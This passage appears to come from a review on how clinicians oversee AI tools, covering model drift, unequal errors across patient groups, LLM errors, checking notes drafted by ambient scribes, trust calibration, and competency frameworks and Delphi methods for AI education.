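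The system could tell cancers from normal mammograms equally well on the old and new images, with an AUC of 0.98 on both. But its threshold was wrong for the new images, which the AUC could not show. New equipment can cause this problem. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer model of one manufacturer's scanner, compared with 6.3% for an older model. If a tool starts flagging far more patients in the week after a scanner is replaced, the clinician should suspect the tool before concluding that more patients are ill.

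Other changes are harder to see. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) lists shifts in diagnostic criteria and reporting standards among the causes of drift. A software update alone can also cause it. In *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* (2025), some breast cancer models generalised adequately to images from updated ultrasound software, but others generalised poorly.

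A tool's performance can also vary between hospitals. Epic's sepsis model had AUCs of 0.82 and 0.85 at two specialist referral centres, compared with 0.90 and 0.92 at two sites that included community or safety-net hospitals. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins outside hospital and is apparent in the emergency department than sepsis that develops later in inpatients with complicated conditions. If they are right, doctors should expect the model to detect sepsis less well on a transplant ward than in the emergency department of the same hospital.

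Individual clinicians cannot reliably detect drift from experience. The London sites found 73 cancers in 9,266 women, and results varied so much from week to week that even the researchers struggled to track accuracy. But clinicians know when a scanner, a form or a guideline has changed, and they can report it. Those reports matter because, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026), hospitals often monitor radiology AI through informal feedback, occasional audits and incident reports.

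### Why errors fall unequally on patients

*An Introduction to AI for Clinicians* (Lee, Carter and colleagues, 2026) explains how most of these models learn. Developers supply many labeled examples, such as X-rays with their diagnoses, and the software adjusts its internal settings (weights) to reduce the total gap between its predictions and the labels. If few of the examples come from a particular group of patients, errors on that group add little to the total, so the finished model can be quite wrong about the group and still score well overall.

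The labels can also be wrong. One of Park and colleagues' experts described a chest X-ray collection in which physicians had reviewed only about 1,000 of 100,000 images, and even those reviews had flaws. Some labels depend on the care that patients received. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so they counted patients with unrecognised, untreated sepsis as not having it. If doctors miss sepsis more often in one group of patients, a model trained on such labels will tend to miss it in that group too, and a test that uses the same labels will not reveal the problem.

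Models also learn irrelevant patterns. Lee and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that links the colour of a patient's gown with length of stay. If intensive care uses a different colour, the link will appear in the data, but it will fail when the hospital changes supplier and the colours change.

Tuttle and colleagues found that Epic's model, using a single alert threshold for all ages, caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34. It wrongly flagged 1% of the younger patients without sepsis and 32% of the older ones. A clinician should therefore not be much reassured by the absence of an alert in a feverish 25-year-old and should expect many false alarms in 80-year-olds. The 35% figure is rough because only 54 of the younger patients had sepsis. Overall performance was similar for men and women and across racial groups.

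Clinicians who read that an AI tool showed "no disparity" should check how many cases each group included. Kelly and colleagues found no systematic differences between demographic groups among 115,973 women, but only 1,132 of the women were of mixed ethnicity. At the study's overall cancer rate, that group would have had about 20 cancers. The system's sensitivity in the group was about 5 percentage points lower than the first human reader's, with an uncertainty range from no difference to 16 points lower. The study included too few of these women to rule out a disparity for them.

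### How language models fail

An LLM produces its answer a word or part of a word at a time, adding what its training makes likely to come next, so the answer is fluent whether or not it is true. *Beyond the Black Box* (Stephenson, Daum and colleagues, 2026) lists invented sources, outdated guidelines and wrong recommendations delivered with high confidence among the known failures. A made-up reference can look real because author names, journal titles and years follow familiar patterns. Tools that search the literature before answering should invent fewer references, but they can still cite a real paper that does not support the claim. The clinician has to open the source and find the relevant passage.

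Omissions need a different check. Suppose a doctor asks for the usual dose of an antibiotic without mentioning that the patient's kidneys are failing. The answer may be correct for most people but dangerous for this patient. Careful reading will not help much, since nothing in the answer is false. It helps more to decide beforehand which facts would change the treatment, include them in the question, and check that the answer deals with each one.

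Answers also vary with the tool and the wording. Stephenson and colleagues had residents at the Mayo Clinic ask their preferred LLM about the same fictional patient. The recommendations often differed, and it was not always obvious which was right. The researchers advise clinicians to rephrase or repeat the question, then check the answer against guidelines or published studies, and finally consider whether it suits the patient. Repeating the question is useful mainly when the answers disagree, which is a clear warning. Agreement is weaker evidence because a model can make the same mistake every time.

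### Reading the intended use and the evidence

Before using an AI tool, a clinician should know what kind it is. *Bridging the gap between AI and traditional teaching methods in medical education* (2026) recommends teaching students to ask whether a tool generates text, predicts an outcome or is a clinically validated decision-support system, and to adjust their trust and supervision accordingly. A general chatbot and a validated risk score may both classify a patient as "high risk", but only the score has a known error rate.

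A statement of intended use names the patients and users, but it may also limit when clinicians should rely on the tool, which is easy to miss. Epic advises against relying on its sepsis score during the first hour unless a complete blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so the model gave no reliable warning before their sepsis began. A triage nurse who knows this will ignore a low score in a patient who has just arrived.

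A clinician reading validation evidence should first check whose patients the researchers used. An internal validation uses patients from the same source as the training data, while an external one uses patients from elsewhere and is a better guide to how the tool will perform at a new hospital. Tests of different versions of a tool may not be comparable. Wong and colleagues tested sepsis models that each site had tuned to its own patients, while Tuttle and colleagues tested the untuned version, so a hospital should find out which version it has.

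A clinician also needs to know what counted as a correct answer. Kelly and colleagues report that Google's system had a sensitivity of 54% for all cancers that came to light within 39 months, including those nobody found at the original screening, and 91% when only cancers found at that screening were counted. The first human reader caught 44% of the larger group, so 54% is a good result. A buyer who compared one company's 91% with another's 54% could easily choose the worse product.

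Clinicians also need to know what information the model used. The first version of Epic's sepsis model included antibiotics among its predictors, and Wong and colleagues think this may have contributed to its poor results in outside tests. Doctors often give antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a model that relies on them may flag only what doctors already suspect. To test the second version more fairly, the researchers counted only the scores from before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis. The AUC was only slightly lower, at 0.80 to 0.90. When the model was right, its typical lead over staff ranged from 1.4 hours at one site to 7.1 hours at another.

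Clinicians cannot always find this information. Tsuei complains that entire columns are sometimes missing from the FDA's database of AI tools. If nobody can produce results for patients like theirs, clinicians should treat the tool as untested in those patients and not base a decision on its output alone.

### How much machine-learning theory?

Clinicians don't need to build a model to learn anything described so far, and educators disagree about how much more they should know. *Introducing Artificial Intelligence Training in Medical Education* (2019) proposed that medical school entrance examinations could test linear algebra and calculus. A more moderate version of the argument is common today. In *Not Replaced, but Reinvented*, Mehta, Mehta and colleagues (2025) want every physician to understand ideas such as pretraining, in which an LLM learns from a huge body of text before anyone adapts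 it to a task. They argue that a doctor who understands this can see why a model might overlook a new disease.

The best reason for clinicians to learn the theory behind AI is that AI often fails without any outward sign. An emergency physician whom Park and colleagues interviewed compared algorithms to engines. A driver can feel a faulty car shake or slow down, but a faulty algorithm keeps producing results that look normal. A clinician who understands how the algorithm works can predict its failures, including ones that no manual lists.

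An invented example from Lee and colleagues' tutorial supports this. A model predicts kidney function from the blood level of a drug that damages the kidneys. It is trained to minimise the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between its predictions and the true values. For one patient with a low drug level, true kidney function is 100 and the model predicts 90. For the patient with the highest level, true function is 55 and the model predicts 65. Both gaps are 10, so both errors count equally in training. A doctor would consider the second error worse, because it puts a patient with damaged kidneys above 60, a common cut-off for impaired function, and may keep them on the drug, while the first is probably harmless. Lee and colleagues use the example only to explain the calculation, but a doctor who follows it will understand why a model with a small average error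 can be dangerous for the patients for whom errors matter most.

Gazquez-Garcia, Sánchez-Bocanegra and Sevillano (2025), in *AI in the Health Sector*, offer an argument against requiring theory: clinicians interpret ultrasound images accurately without fully understanding the physics. In their review of published work on AI skills, judging whether a tool is accurate and valid came up more often than programming or mathematics. The kidney example can support this view too, because a doctor who asks how far off the model is at high drug levels will discover the problem without knowing about squared error.

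The other objection is that mastering AI would take time from the medical skills a doctor must have, a fear one student expressed in *Perceptions of undergraduate medical students on artificial intelligence in medicine* (2024), a survey from Palestine. A professor of prosthodontics told Park and colleagues that students who neglect the basics of their field cannot tell whether an AI-generated design follows those basics. The wound care experiments give this argument some support, because participants with certified training in wounds accepted fewer wrong recommendations.

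Neither side has good evidence on whether theory helps clinicians catch errors. The practical case for the critical user seems stronger, though clinicians still need enough theory to know which questions to ask. The doctor in the kidney example has to suspect that an average can hide something. That requires understanding how AI tools are trained, which a short course can teach without calculus.

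Part of the disagreement comes from not specifying which clinicians are meant. Ng, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence education*, divide clinicians into consumers, translators and developers, and link the teaching of AI to evidence-based medicine, the practice of basing care on critically appraised research. Most doctors will use AI without building it, just as they read trials without running them. According to NUS Medicine's *Medical Curricula should be AI-focused* (2023), consumers need to know enough to choose suitable tools and use them in care. Translators understand data structures well enough to apply machine learning to clinical problems, and developers design new systems. The curriculum should cater mainly to consumers, with optional courses for the rest. In *Assessing AI Awareness and Identifying Essential Competencies* (2024), the lecturers who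 wanted students to learn the programming languages Python and R were being reasonable if they meant future developers. Most of the clinicians interviewed for the same study opposed teaching programming to everyone, which makes sense for students who will be consumers.

The division leaves open who should be able to choose a tool. Ng and colleagues treat this as a basic ability that every consumer needs, whereas Tsuei places it at the top of a hierarchy, above understanding how LLMs work and using them well. Tsuei also argues that it is becoming more important than skill in writing prompts, the instructions that users give to an LLM. The evidence is a study of medical examination questions, in which better prompts improved the answers but helped more advanced models less. If this trend continues, clinicians will gain more from time spent comparing models than from time spent refining prompts.

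This is persuasive about phrasing, but an examination question already contains the facts needed to answer it, whereas a clinician on a ward has to decide which facts to include. Even an excellent model cannot account for a failing kidney that nobody has mentioned. Many clinicians also use whatever tool their employer has bought, so they often choose only whether to use it for a given patient.

Choosing well also depends on performance figures that suppliers may not publish. Tsuei hopes that doctors who learn to ask for these figures will push suppliers to provide them, especially as competing LLMs become interchangeable and doctors face liability for a poor choice. Tsuei concedes that the precedent of electronic records is discouraging, since doctors were complaining about their usability in 2004 and still were in 2025.

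## Which skills and attitudes does oversight require?

A doctor can know how language models fail and still paste in a question, skim the answer and act on it. Teaching or assessing oversight therefore requires describing what the clinician should do, in enough detail that a colleague could watch them do it and correct mistakes.

In an invented case, a 34-year-old woman tells her GP that she has had sharp chest pain for two days, that it is worse when she breathes in, and that she feels slightly breathless. She takes the combined contraceptive pill. The GP suspects a chest infection, but the symptoms also fit a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The GP decides to ask an LLM.

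### Forming a view before seeing the answer

The usual advice is for clinicians to commit to an opinion before consulting an AI tool. A GP might write "probably infection, clot possible" before opening an LLM, so that they can compare its answer with their own. Experiments support this advice less strongly than one might expect.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read 40 X-rays of dogs with an AI tool. Some saw the tool's findings from the start, and others only after recording a provisional diagnosis. Those who answered first took no longer, but they rarely revised their answers and agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first therefore protected them from some bad advice but also led them to reject some good advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces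 susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, supports the finding that answering first protects against bad advice and raises the same concern that people may cling to their first answer.

There is also evidence that clinicians diagnose more accurately when they see suggestions early. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014), 297 GPs in England diagnosed nine simulated patients, including one whose pulmonary embolism resembled a chest infection. GPs who saw a list of possible diagnoses before questioning the patient were right in 69% of cases, compared with 63% for those who saw no list. Seeing a list only after giving a diagnosis made no clear difference (65%). The researchers suspect that doctors become less open to suggestions once they have settled on a cause. The early lists averaged 17 diagnoses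 and always included the correct one, so the experiment could not show how much harm a misleading list does.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial closest to the GP's situation. Seventy US physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. The others scored 75% unaided and 82% after seeing the AI's response to their answers. The gap between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect only a gap of about 10 points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient. But the order made almost no difference in the mammography experiment with secretly altered advice.

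The physicians who answered first also pasted their answers into the system, so its second opinion was not independent. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI listed all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% of the time when it had not. Some of the apparent disadvantage of answering first may therefore come from giving the AI the physician's diagnoses.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how a clinician's reasoning affects a model's diagnoses, using 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight models. Each model received the case alone, then the case with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis. When the clinician's list lacked the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average than with the case alone.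 The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, while Gemini 3 Pro with extended reasoning barely changed. When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 points more often, partly because they copied it from the list.

Agreement from an LLM that has already read the clinician's opinion is weak confirmation. The clinician can write down a view, leave it out of the question, and share it afterwards if they want to discuss it. Telling the LLM that the clinician is uncertain also helps. In three newer models, this recovered the accuracy lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input.

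Keeping the clinician's and the AI's opinions independent seems to matter more than which comes first. The evidence slightly favours seeing the AI's list of diagnoses early if the main danger is that the clinician will never think of the right one. Answering before seeing the AI's output makes more sense when the clinician can judge the case well unaided and the tool gives a single verdict that might sway them.

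### From the suggestion to the decision

Before asking the tool, the GP checks that it is meant for diagnosis in adults and that the practice allows staff to enter patient details. They then list the facts that could change the answer, such as pulse, oxygen level, recent surgery and medicines. No trial described here isolates the effect of this step, so including it is a matter of judgement. In this case the GP is in a hurry and leaves out the pill.

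According to the LLM's output, an infection is most likely and a clot is possible, but a standard checklist rules out a clot without a blood test. The GP compares this with their own note. Infection comes first in both, so the new claim is that the patient needs no blood test.

That is the claim to verify, because it would change the patient's care. Sánchez suggests that checking everything is unrealistic because checking a diagnosis in prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching it unaided, whereas a radiologist can inspect a marked spot quickly. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it gives the GP a good reason to choose one decisive claim and check it properly. The GP looks up the checklist and finds that one of its eight conditions is that the patient takes no oestrogen. The combined pill contains oestrogen, so the checklist cannot exclude a clot in this patient. The LLM's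 answer may have been correct for the patient the GP described.

The GP orders the blood test. The GP has accepted only part of the LLM's advice, keeping its list of diagnoses but rejecting its conclusion about testing. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, call this advice adaptation. They gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult sepsis cases and asked them to choose how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give. Five experts had rated every possible choice beforehand.

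Adapting a tool's recommendation is a real skill, but one experiment with physicians does not establish that it makes advice from a weak tool worth having. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment made an optimal choice in 56.3% of decisions, whereas following the recommendation every time would have produced 31.8%. When the advice was poor, those who chose a treatment close to the recommended one did far better than those who chose something quite different. Some also wrote that the advice had made them reconsider the patient. However, physicians with no advice made an optimal choice in 47.1% of decisions, and the difference from 56.3% could be due to chance. The physicians who saw recommendations also copied some bad ones. They chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions, while physicians with no advice chose that same treatment in 8.0%, and the increase was not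 clearly smaller when the recommendation was poor.

The GP then records their first impression, the LLM's suggestion and the reason for the test. Sánchez cites a professional-ethics article by Sokol, which advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, giving a reason other than that a system produced it. This advice is an opinion, but a sensible one, because the record lets a later reviewer see where the clinician and the tool disagreed.

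Next, the GP tells the patient what happened: "I think this is an infection. I also used an AI program, which mentioned a clot. Because you take the pill, I'd like a blood test to be sure." Finally, the GP reports that the LLM applied the checklist but its output included no question about oestrogen. The report should include the GP's question exactly as typed, because otherwise the supplier cannot tell how much of the error came from the missing fact. Reporting also depends on judgement, but if the GP doesn't report the problem, the supplier may never learn of it.

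### Reviewing a scribe's note

Suppose an ambient scribe drafts the note of the same consultation. The patient's sister, who was in the room, mentioned that she had once had a clot in her own leg. The draft records the clot as the patient's. It also leaves out the pill and says that the patient has no calf swelling, although the GP did not examine her legs. The wrong attribution, the omission and the invented statement could all mislead the next doctor about the patient's risk.

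Each type of error needs its own check. To find invented statements, the GP goes through the findings, including the negative ones, and asks whether anyone said or did what the note describes. To find omissions, the GP lists the essential facts before reading the draft. To find misattributions, the GP asks who said each thing and about whom. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, which draws on interviews with 30 clinicians in California, reports mistakes over who was speaking as one reason for corrections.

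In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes from 2024 and found omissions in 18%, invented statements in 11.5% and material that did not belong in 9.3%. These figures include only the errors the physicians noticed. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an analysis of 12,999 sentences from LLM-written notes, of which 1.47% contained invented statements. About 44% of those statements could have affected diagnosis or treatment. If such errors were independent, a 30-sentence note would have about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one invented statement.

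A single wrong word in an AI-drafted note may put a patient at risk. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that got only 2% of its entries wrong, but recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies and replaced one drug in a combination tablet with another. Busy clinicians may want to start with the parts that colleagues correct most. Across 200 consultations in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, these were orders for tests and procedures (40%), symptoms (30%), prescriptions (27%) and diagnoses (26%). Those percentages depend partly on what clinicians noticed, so they are a poor guide to omissions.

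Checking the draft against memory fails when the clinician heard the wrong thing. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations containing 20 interpreter errors. One scribe repeated 11 of them in the note and the other repeated 12. Of the ten errors in which the interpreter misreported the patient's words, the scribes repeated eight and ten. A doctor who does not speak the patient's language would remember the same mistranslation, so it is safer to confirm the key facts with the patient through the interpreter before the visit ends.

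Trainees have particular reason to practise this kind of review. An evaluation at five US academic centres found that residents using scribes saved 94 minutes per eight scheduled hours, compared with 13 for users overall. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, who cite these figures, point out that writing notes has also taught trainees to set priorities and justify decisions. A fluent draft invites quick acceptance instead. None of the AI curricula they identified among 25 leading US medical schools explicitly covered scribes. They propose a framework with four parts:

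| Ability | Exercise | What educators measure |
|---|---|---|
| Error detection | Correct a draft with planted errors after a simulated consultation | Errors found and corrected, by type |
| Clinical reconciliation | Rework a draft that has the right facts but the wrong emphasis, and explain the changes | Quality of the reasons and agreement with a reference note |
| Independent generation | Write a full note with the AI switched off | Quality of notes over time |
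| Trust calibration | Decide whether to use, edit or override drafts from easy and difficult consultations | Agreement with experts, and confidence compared with errors found |

Clinical reconciliation is the least obvious of these. A draft about the GP's patient might be complete and accurate but open with the suspected infection and mention the pill only in a list of medicines. The next doctor would then struggle to see why the GP had ordered a test for a clot. A first-year student could spot a wrong dose, but noticing this problem takes clinical experience, so Raka and colleagues would teach reconciliation later than error detection.

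Comparing trainees' confidence with the errors they found is also useful. If a trainee believes they caught nine of ten planted errors but caught only five, the comparison shows them that they overestimated their own checking, which they could not learn from a lecture on AI.

Raka and colleagues link each part of the framework to a risk named in DEFT-AI, a method for supervising trainees who use AI, but say that the framework still needs testing. They know of no study that has measured whether trainees catch the errors in notes they sign. They would introduce AI scribes only after trainees can write sound notes themselves, but leave the timing to future research. *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* proposes basing the timing on each learner's demonstrated ability. This seems fairer than introducing scribes in a fixed year of training, though it requires supervisors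 to read a lot of notes.

### Attitudes as behaviour

Educators can define attitudes as precisely as skills by describing what a clinician with the right attitude would do. Calibrated trust is an example. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), appropriate reliance means both telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. A GP who doubts the LLM's answer but follows it because the clinic is running late meets only the first requirement.

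Readiness to override AI advice and readiness to be corrected by it show up in different cases. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts decisions by whether the person was right at first, whether the AI was right, and whether the person changed their mind. Clinicians show readiness to override when they keep a correct answer against wrong advice, and readiness to be corrected when they drop a wrong answer for correct advice. A clinician who never changes their mind would therefore look excellent in a test containing only bad advice. Sorting cases this way requires a record of the clinician's first opinion, and cases where that opinion matches the advice provide no evidence about reliance.

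Teaching clinicians general scepticism to counter automation bias can also harm patients. When a tool is usually right, a clinician who indiscriminately rejects more of its advice will mostly reject correct advice. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* tested an AI that displayed its uncertainty in a simulated pharmacy task. When a medicine was correctly filled and the AI advised accepting it, pharmacists using the AI were more likely to reject it than pharmacists working alone. In practice, patients might have waited longer for their medicine.

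Suspicion of AI can help when clinicians apply it to the right cases. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined how second readers responded to a first reading by AI or by a person. After a wrong first reading, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the reading came from AI rather than a person. But the second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly identified. Raka and colleagues think that training may need to shift towards preventing under-reliance as tools improve. A clinician who learned to distrust a 2023 model needs to reassess that distrust when the software changes.

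Accepting responsibility means that clinicians sign only what they have checked, can give a clinical reason for the decision, and acknowledge their part in any error. The GP should state in the fault report that they left out the pill, even though the LLM should have asked about it.

Being open with patients about the use of AI may reduce their trust. In two experiments with written scenarios, *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that people trusted the consultation less when the AI helped with the diagnosis than when it gave only descriptive support. Some participants said, without being asked, that they preferred the physician to form an assessment before seeing the AI's. The 570 participants in the second experiment had an average age of 25 and were not deciding about their own care, so older or sicker patients may react differently. Hiding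 the AI would avoid the loss of trust only until the patient found out. The GP can instead explain honestly what they thought themselves, what the AI added and what they checked.

### Teaching and assessing attitudes

Courses may neglect the attitudes that oversight requires. In *AI-PACE*, McGrath, Kim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 articles on AI education for US doctors, published from 2016 to 2025. They found that frameworks consistently under-represented attitudes, values and emotions, which educators call the affective domain. They named trust calibration, recognising automation bias and preserving empathy as the main gaps.

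The review is modest evidence for this, because one person screened the 643 records and the team was looking for gaps that a new framework could fill. The result also depends on what counts as an attitude. Four of the five earlier frameworks that McGrath and colleagues compare in detail include ethics or humane care, so the gap is mainly in clinicians' attitudes toward the tool.

McGrath and colleagues propose that clinicians treat AI output like the work of a junior colleague whose strengths and weaknesses they get to know. Students would study cases in which AI failed and practise explaining AI-generated diagnoses to actors playing patients. Courses would also drop the old view of LLMs as mere word repeaters and base scepticism on current limitations. Studying only failures could teach students to distrust AI in general and reject good advice, so a course should also include cases in which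 the AI was right and the clinician wrong.

Everett and colleagues asked physicians whether they were open to using AI for complex clinical reasoning, and agreement rose from 91% before a one-hour session to 99% after it. Nearly all said that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses. Yet among physicians who gave their own answers before consulting the AI, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after they consulted it. Their greater enthusiasm does not show that they knew when to rely on the tool.

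The attitudes clinicians report in questionnaires may not predict how well they oversee AI. In the wound experiment, clinicians' stated trust in AI had no significant effect on whether they decided correctly. McGrath and colleagues call for research that measures behaviour and patient outcomes, but their pilot course at the University of California, Davis, will measure students' preparedness with a readiness scale.

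Behaviour is better evidence, but a single action can have several causes. A doctor may override a tool after careful thought, out of dislike for computers, or because an examiner is watching. Assessors can narrow down the cause by looking at many decisions, some where the tool's advice was correct and some where it was wrong, and by asking the doctor for reasons. This still shows only how the doctor behaves when somebody is checking.

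## How are the standards set, and what do the main frameworks ask for?

Most published standards for overseeing AI are competency frameworks, which list what a profession expects its members to be able to do. Universities, teaching hospitals and professional bodies have produced dozens of them, mainly as advice to educators and employers rather than as rules. Because there was little research showing which abilities prevent harm, the frameworks are based mostly on expert opinion. How far to trust a framework depends on which experts its developers consulted and how they used the answers.

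### Interviewing experts

Russell, Lovett Novak and colleagues (2023), in *Competencies for the Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools by Health Care Professionals*, interviewed 15 experts in the use of AI tools in health care. They sorted the transcripts by theme, drafted statements of competency and sent the drafts to the experts for comment. The researchers then settled the final version among themselves. It has six domains and 25 subcompetencies. A clinician should be able to:

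- explain what AI is and what it does in health care
- explain how social, economic and political systems influence AI tools
- combine AI output with other information when planning a patient's care
- evaluate a tool's accuracy, safety and biases
- adapt when a tool changes the team's roles and workflow
- keep learning and improving their practice as they use AI.

Interviews are good for finding abilities that nobody had thought to list. Someone who has only read about AI might not realise that a new alert changes who phones whom at night, the kind of effect the workflow domain covers. But 15 interviews cannot show how many clinicians share a view, and people chosen for their experience with AI may rate AI skills more highly than their colleagues do. The interviews took place in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so the experts had little reason to think about checking long, fluent AI-written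 text.

In *A Competency Framework for Medical AI Education*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) drafted their framework before consulting experts, combining UNESCO's general AI competencies for students with Miller's pyramid and earlier medical proposals. The draft had six dimensions: patient-centred care, ethics and transparency, privacy and security, technical proficiency, bias and health equity, and generative AI (including LLMs). They then put open questions to 24 experts in Singapore: six hospital administrators, eight medical professionals and ten university instructors.

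The experts' answers led the researchers to refine several definitions but not to add a dimension. This supports the draft framework less than it seems to, because the researchers sorted the answers into categories taken from that draft. They did look for comments that fit no category, but sorting answers this way tends to confirm the existing categories. Generative AI is one of the six dimensions, although only five of the 24 experts mentioned bringing it into clinical work, while 23 mentioned skills in applying AI. Including it was probably right, but the researchers based that decision on their own reading of the field, not on what most of the experts said.

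The framework's main advantage is that it describes each dimension at all four levels of Miller's pyramid. For generative AI, a student who *knows* can recognise its limitations, and one who *knows how* can identify the risk of invented content. A student who *shows how* validates output in a set task and writes safe prompts. A clinician who *does* verifies output before using it in a patient's care and discloses its limitations. A teacher can use this progression to decide what to expect of a second-year student and of a resident.

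### Rating by a Delphi panel

A Delphi study also measures agreement among panel members, who rate a list of proposed items separately and anonymously. The organisers send back a summary of the ratings and comments, revise the items and ask the panel to rate them again. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior member to disagree with a professor. There is no accepted standard for consensus, so the organisers have to define it themselves.

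Simoni, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *What and when*, used this method to decide what medical students should learn about AI. The panel for the first three rounds was 14 first-year medical students and two educators at the University of Navarra in Spain. After expert talks and a journal club on AI, the panel proposed 134 learning objectives, which the two educators merged into 77. Two rounds of rating, with further merging and rewording, reduced these to 35. Ten outside experts, nine of them medical educators, then reviewed the list. The final version has seven competencies and 37 learning objectives.

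The choice of first-year students is unusual. Simoni and colleagues argue that students have a stake in their own curriculum and were among the first to use LLMs. That makes them good judges of how students use AI to study, but they seem less qualified to judge what a doctor needs on a ward. Simoni and colleagues acknowledge that limited clinical exposure may have shaped the students' preferences.

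The outside experts proposed the competency on critically appraising AI's strengths, limitations, risks and bias, as well as an objective on reducing over-reliance. These are among the items closest to oversight, but neither went through a rating round. The outside experts had all endorsed the 35 existing objectives, and the research team added the new items by agreement at a final meeting. The research team, not the panel, also recommended the year for teaching each objective, which is the "when" in the title.

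#### How the definition of consensus affects the result

Cai and colleagues asked a Delphi panel of nine educators to rate a training programme based on the framework, so the panel's agreement does not validate the framework itself. The programme had five modules, each with five elements: content, learning goals, teaching activities, learning resources and assessment. The panel rated all 25 elements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

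In the first round, an element had to pass three tests: more than 75% of the panel rated it 4 or 5, more than 49.23% rated it 5, and the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the ratings) was no more than 1. The table applies these tests to two invented sets of ratings and two real ones.

| Element | Ratings from nine educators | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 5 | First-round result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
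| Invented example A | Five 4s, four 5s | 100% | 44.4% | No consensus |
| Invented example B | Four 4s, five 5s | 100% | 55.6% | Consensus |
| Assessment, ethics module | One 3 or lower, four 4s, four 5s | 88.9% | 44.4% | No consensus |
| Learning resources, ethics module | Three 3s or lower, six 5s | 66.7% | 66.7% | No consensus |

In example A, every educator agrees with the element, but it fails because only four of the nine agree strongly. It would pass if one educator changed a 4 to a 5. The two real elements failed for different reasons. Most of the panel liked the assessment plan without being enthusiastic, but they disagreed about the learning resources.

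The 49.23% cut-off is the average share of top scores (63.11%) minus one standard deviation (13.88 points). The average matches 142 scores of five among the panel's 225 ratings, so the cut-off seems to come from the panel's own scores. A panel that gave fewer top scores could therefore have had a lower cut-off. With nine raters, at least five must give the top score to meet the cut-off.

Sixteen of the 25 elements passed the first round. The second round required only that more than 80% of the panel rate an element 4 or 5, and the remaining nine all passed. Six of those nine, including all five assessment plans, had already scored 88.9% on that measure in the first round, so they would have passed the second-round test without revision. Cai and colleagues say they set their criteria in advance, so there is no reason to suspect that they relaxed them to get a better result. Even so, the "complete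 consensus" on the programme depends partly on the second round no longer requiring top scores.

Simoni and colleagues used a 7-point scale and kept an objective if its median rating was at least 6 and its interquartile range no more than 2. Suppose eight of 16 panel members rate an objective 7, five rate it 5 and three rate it 1. The median is 6 and the interquartile range is 2, so the objective passes, although half the panel rated it below 6. An educator who reads that a panel "reached consensus" may want to check how much disagreement the rule allowed.

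The choice of panel also matters. Simoni and colleagues compare their Navarra panel's results with those of two earlier Delphi studies. A Korean study treated most competencies in the clinical use of AI as optional, while the Navarra panel considered them essential. A Turkish panel of 75, including three students, reached only weak consensus on teaching how AI systems are trained and how to tell patients about AI, both of which the Navarra panel strongly supported. Simoni and colleagues suggest that advances in AI may explain the difference from the Korean study. That is plausible, but the cause is unclear because the panels also differed in country and seniority.

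### What the proposals have in common

Hunt, Sprehe and colleagues (2026), in *What the AI era doctor should know*, reviewed proposals for medical students published up to July 2025. They found 54 publications from 22 countries, broke the relevant text into 564 statements, and grouped these into seven domains, 37 competencies and 170 learning objectives.

| Domain | Publications that cover it (of 54) |
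|---|---|
| Theory and foundations of AI | 46 |
| Ethics | 37 |
| Critical appraisal of AI output | 35 |
| Clinical applications | 34 |
| Law and regulation | 26 |
| Professionalism | 24 |
| Research and innovation | 13 |

The proposals cover the basics of AI more often than the work of overseeing it. Twenty publications included AI's core concepts, but only nine included model performance and errors, and eight included implementation and quality assurance. Hunt and colleagues warn that these counts reflect how often topics are written about, not how important they are. Some authors may also have thought that a general phrase such as "critically evaluate AI" covered a model's errors.

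Most of the 54 publications (36) described competencies that had not been tried out. Six reported a pilot, and only eight had evaluated outcomes. Twenty-four of the 54 were editorials or opinion pieces.

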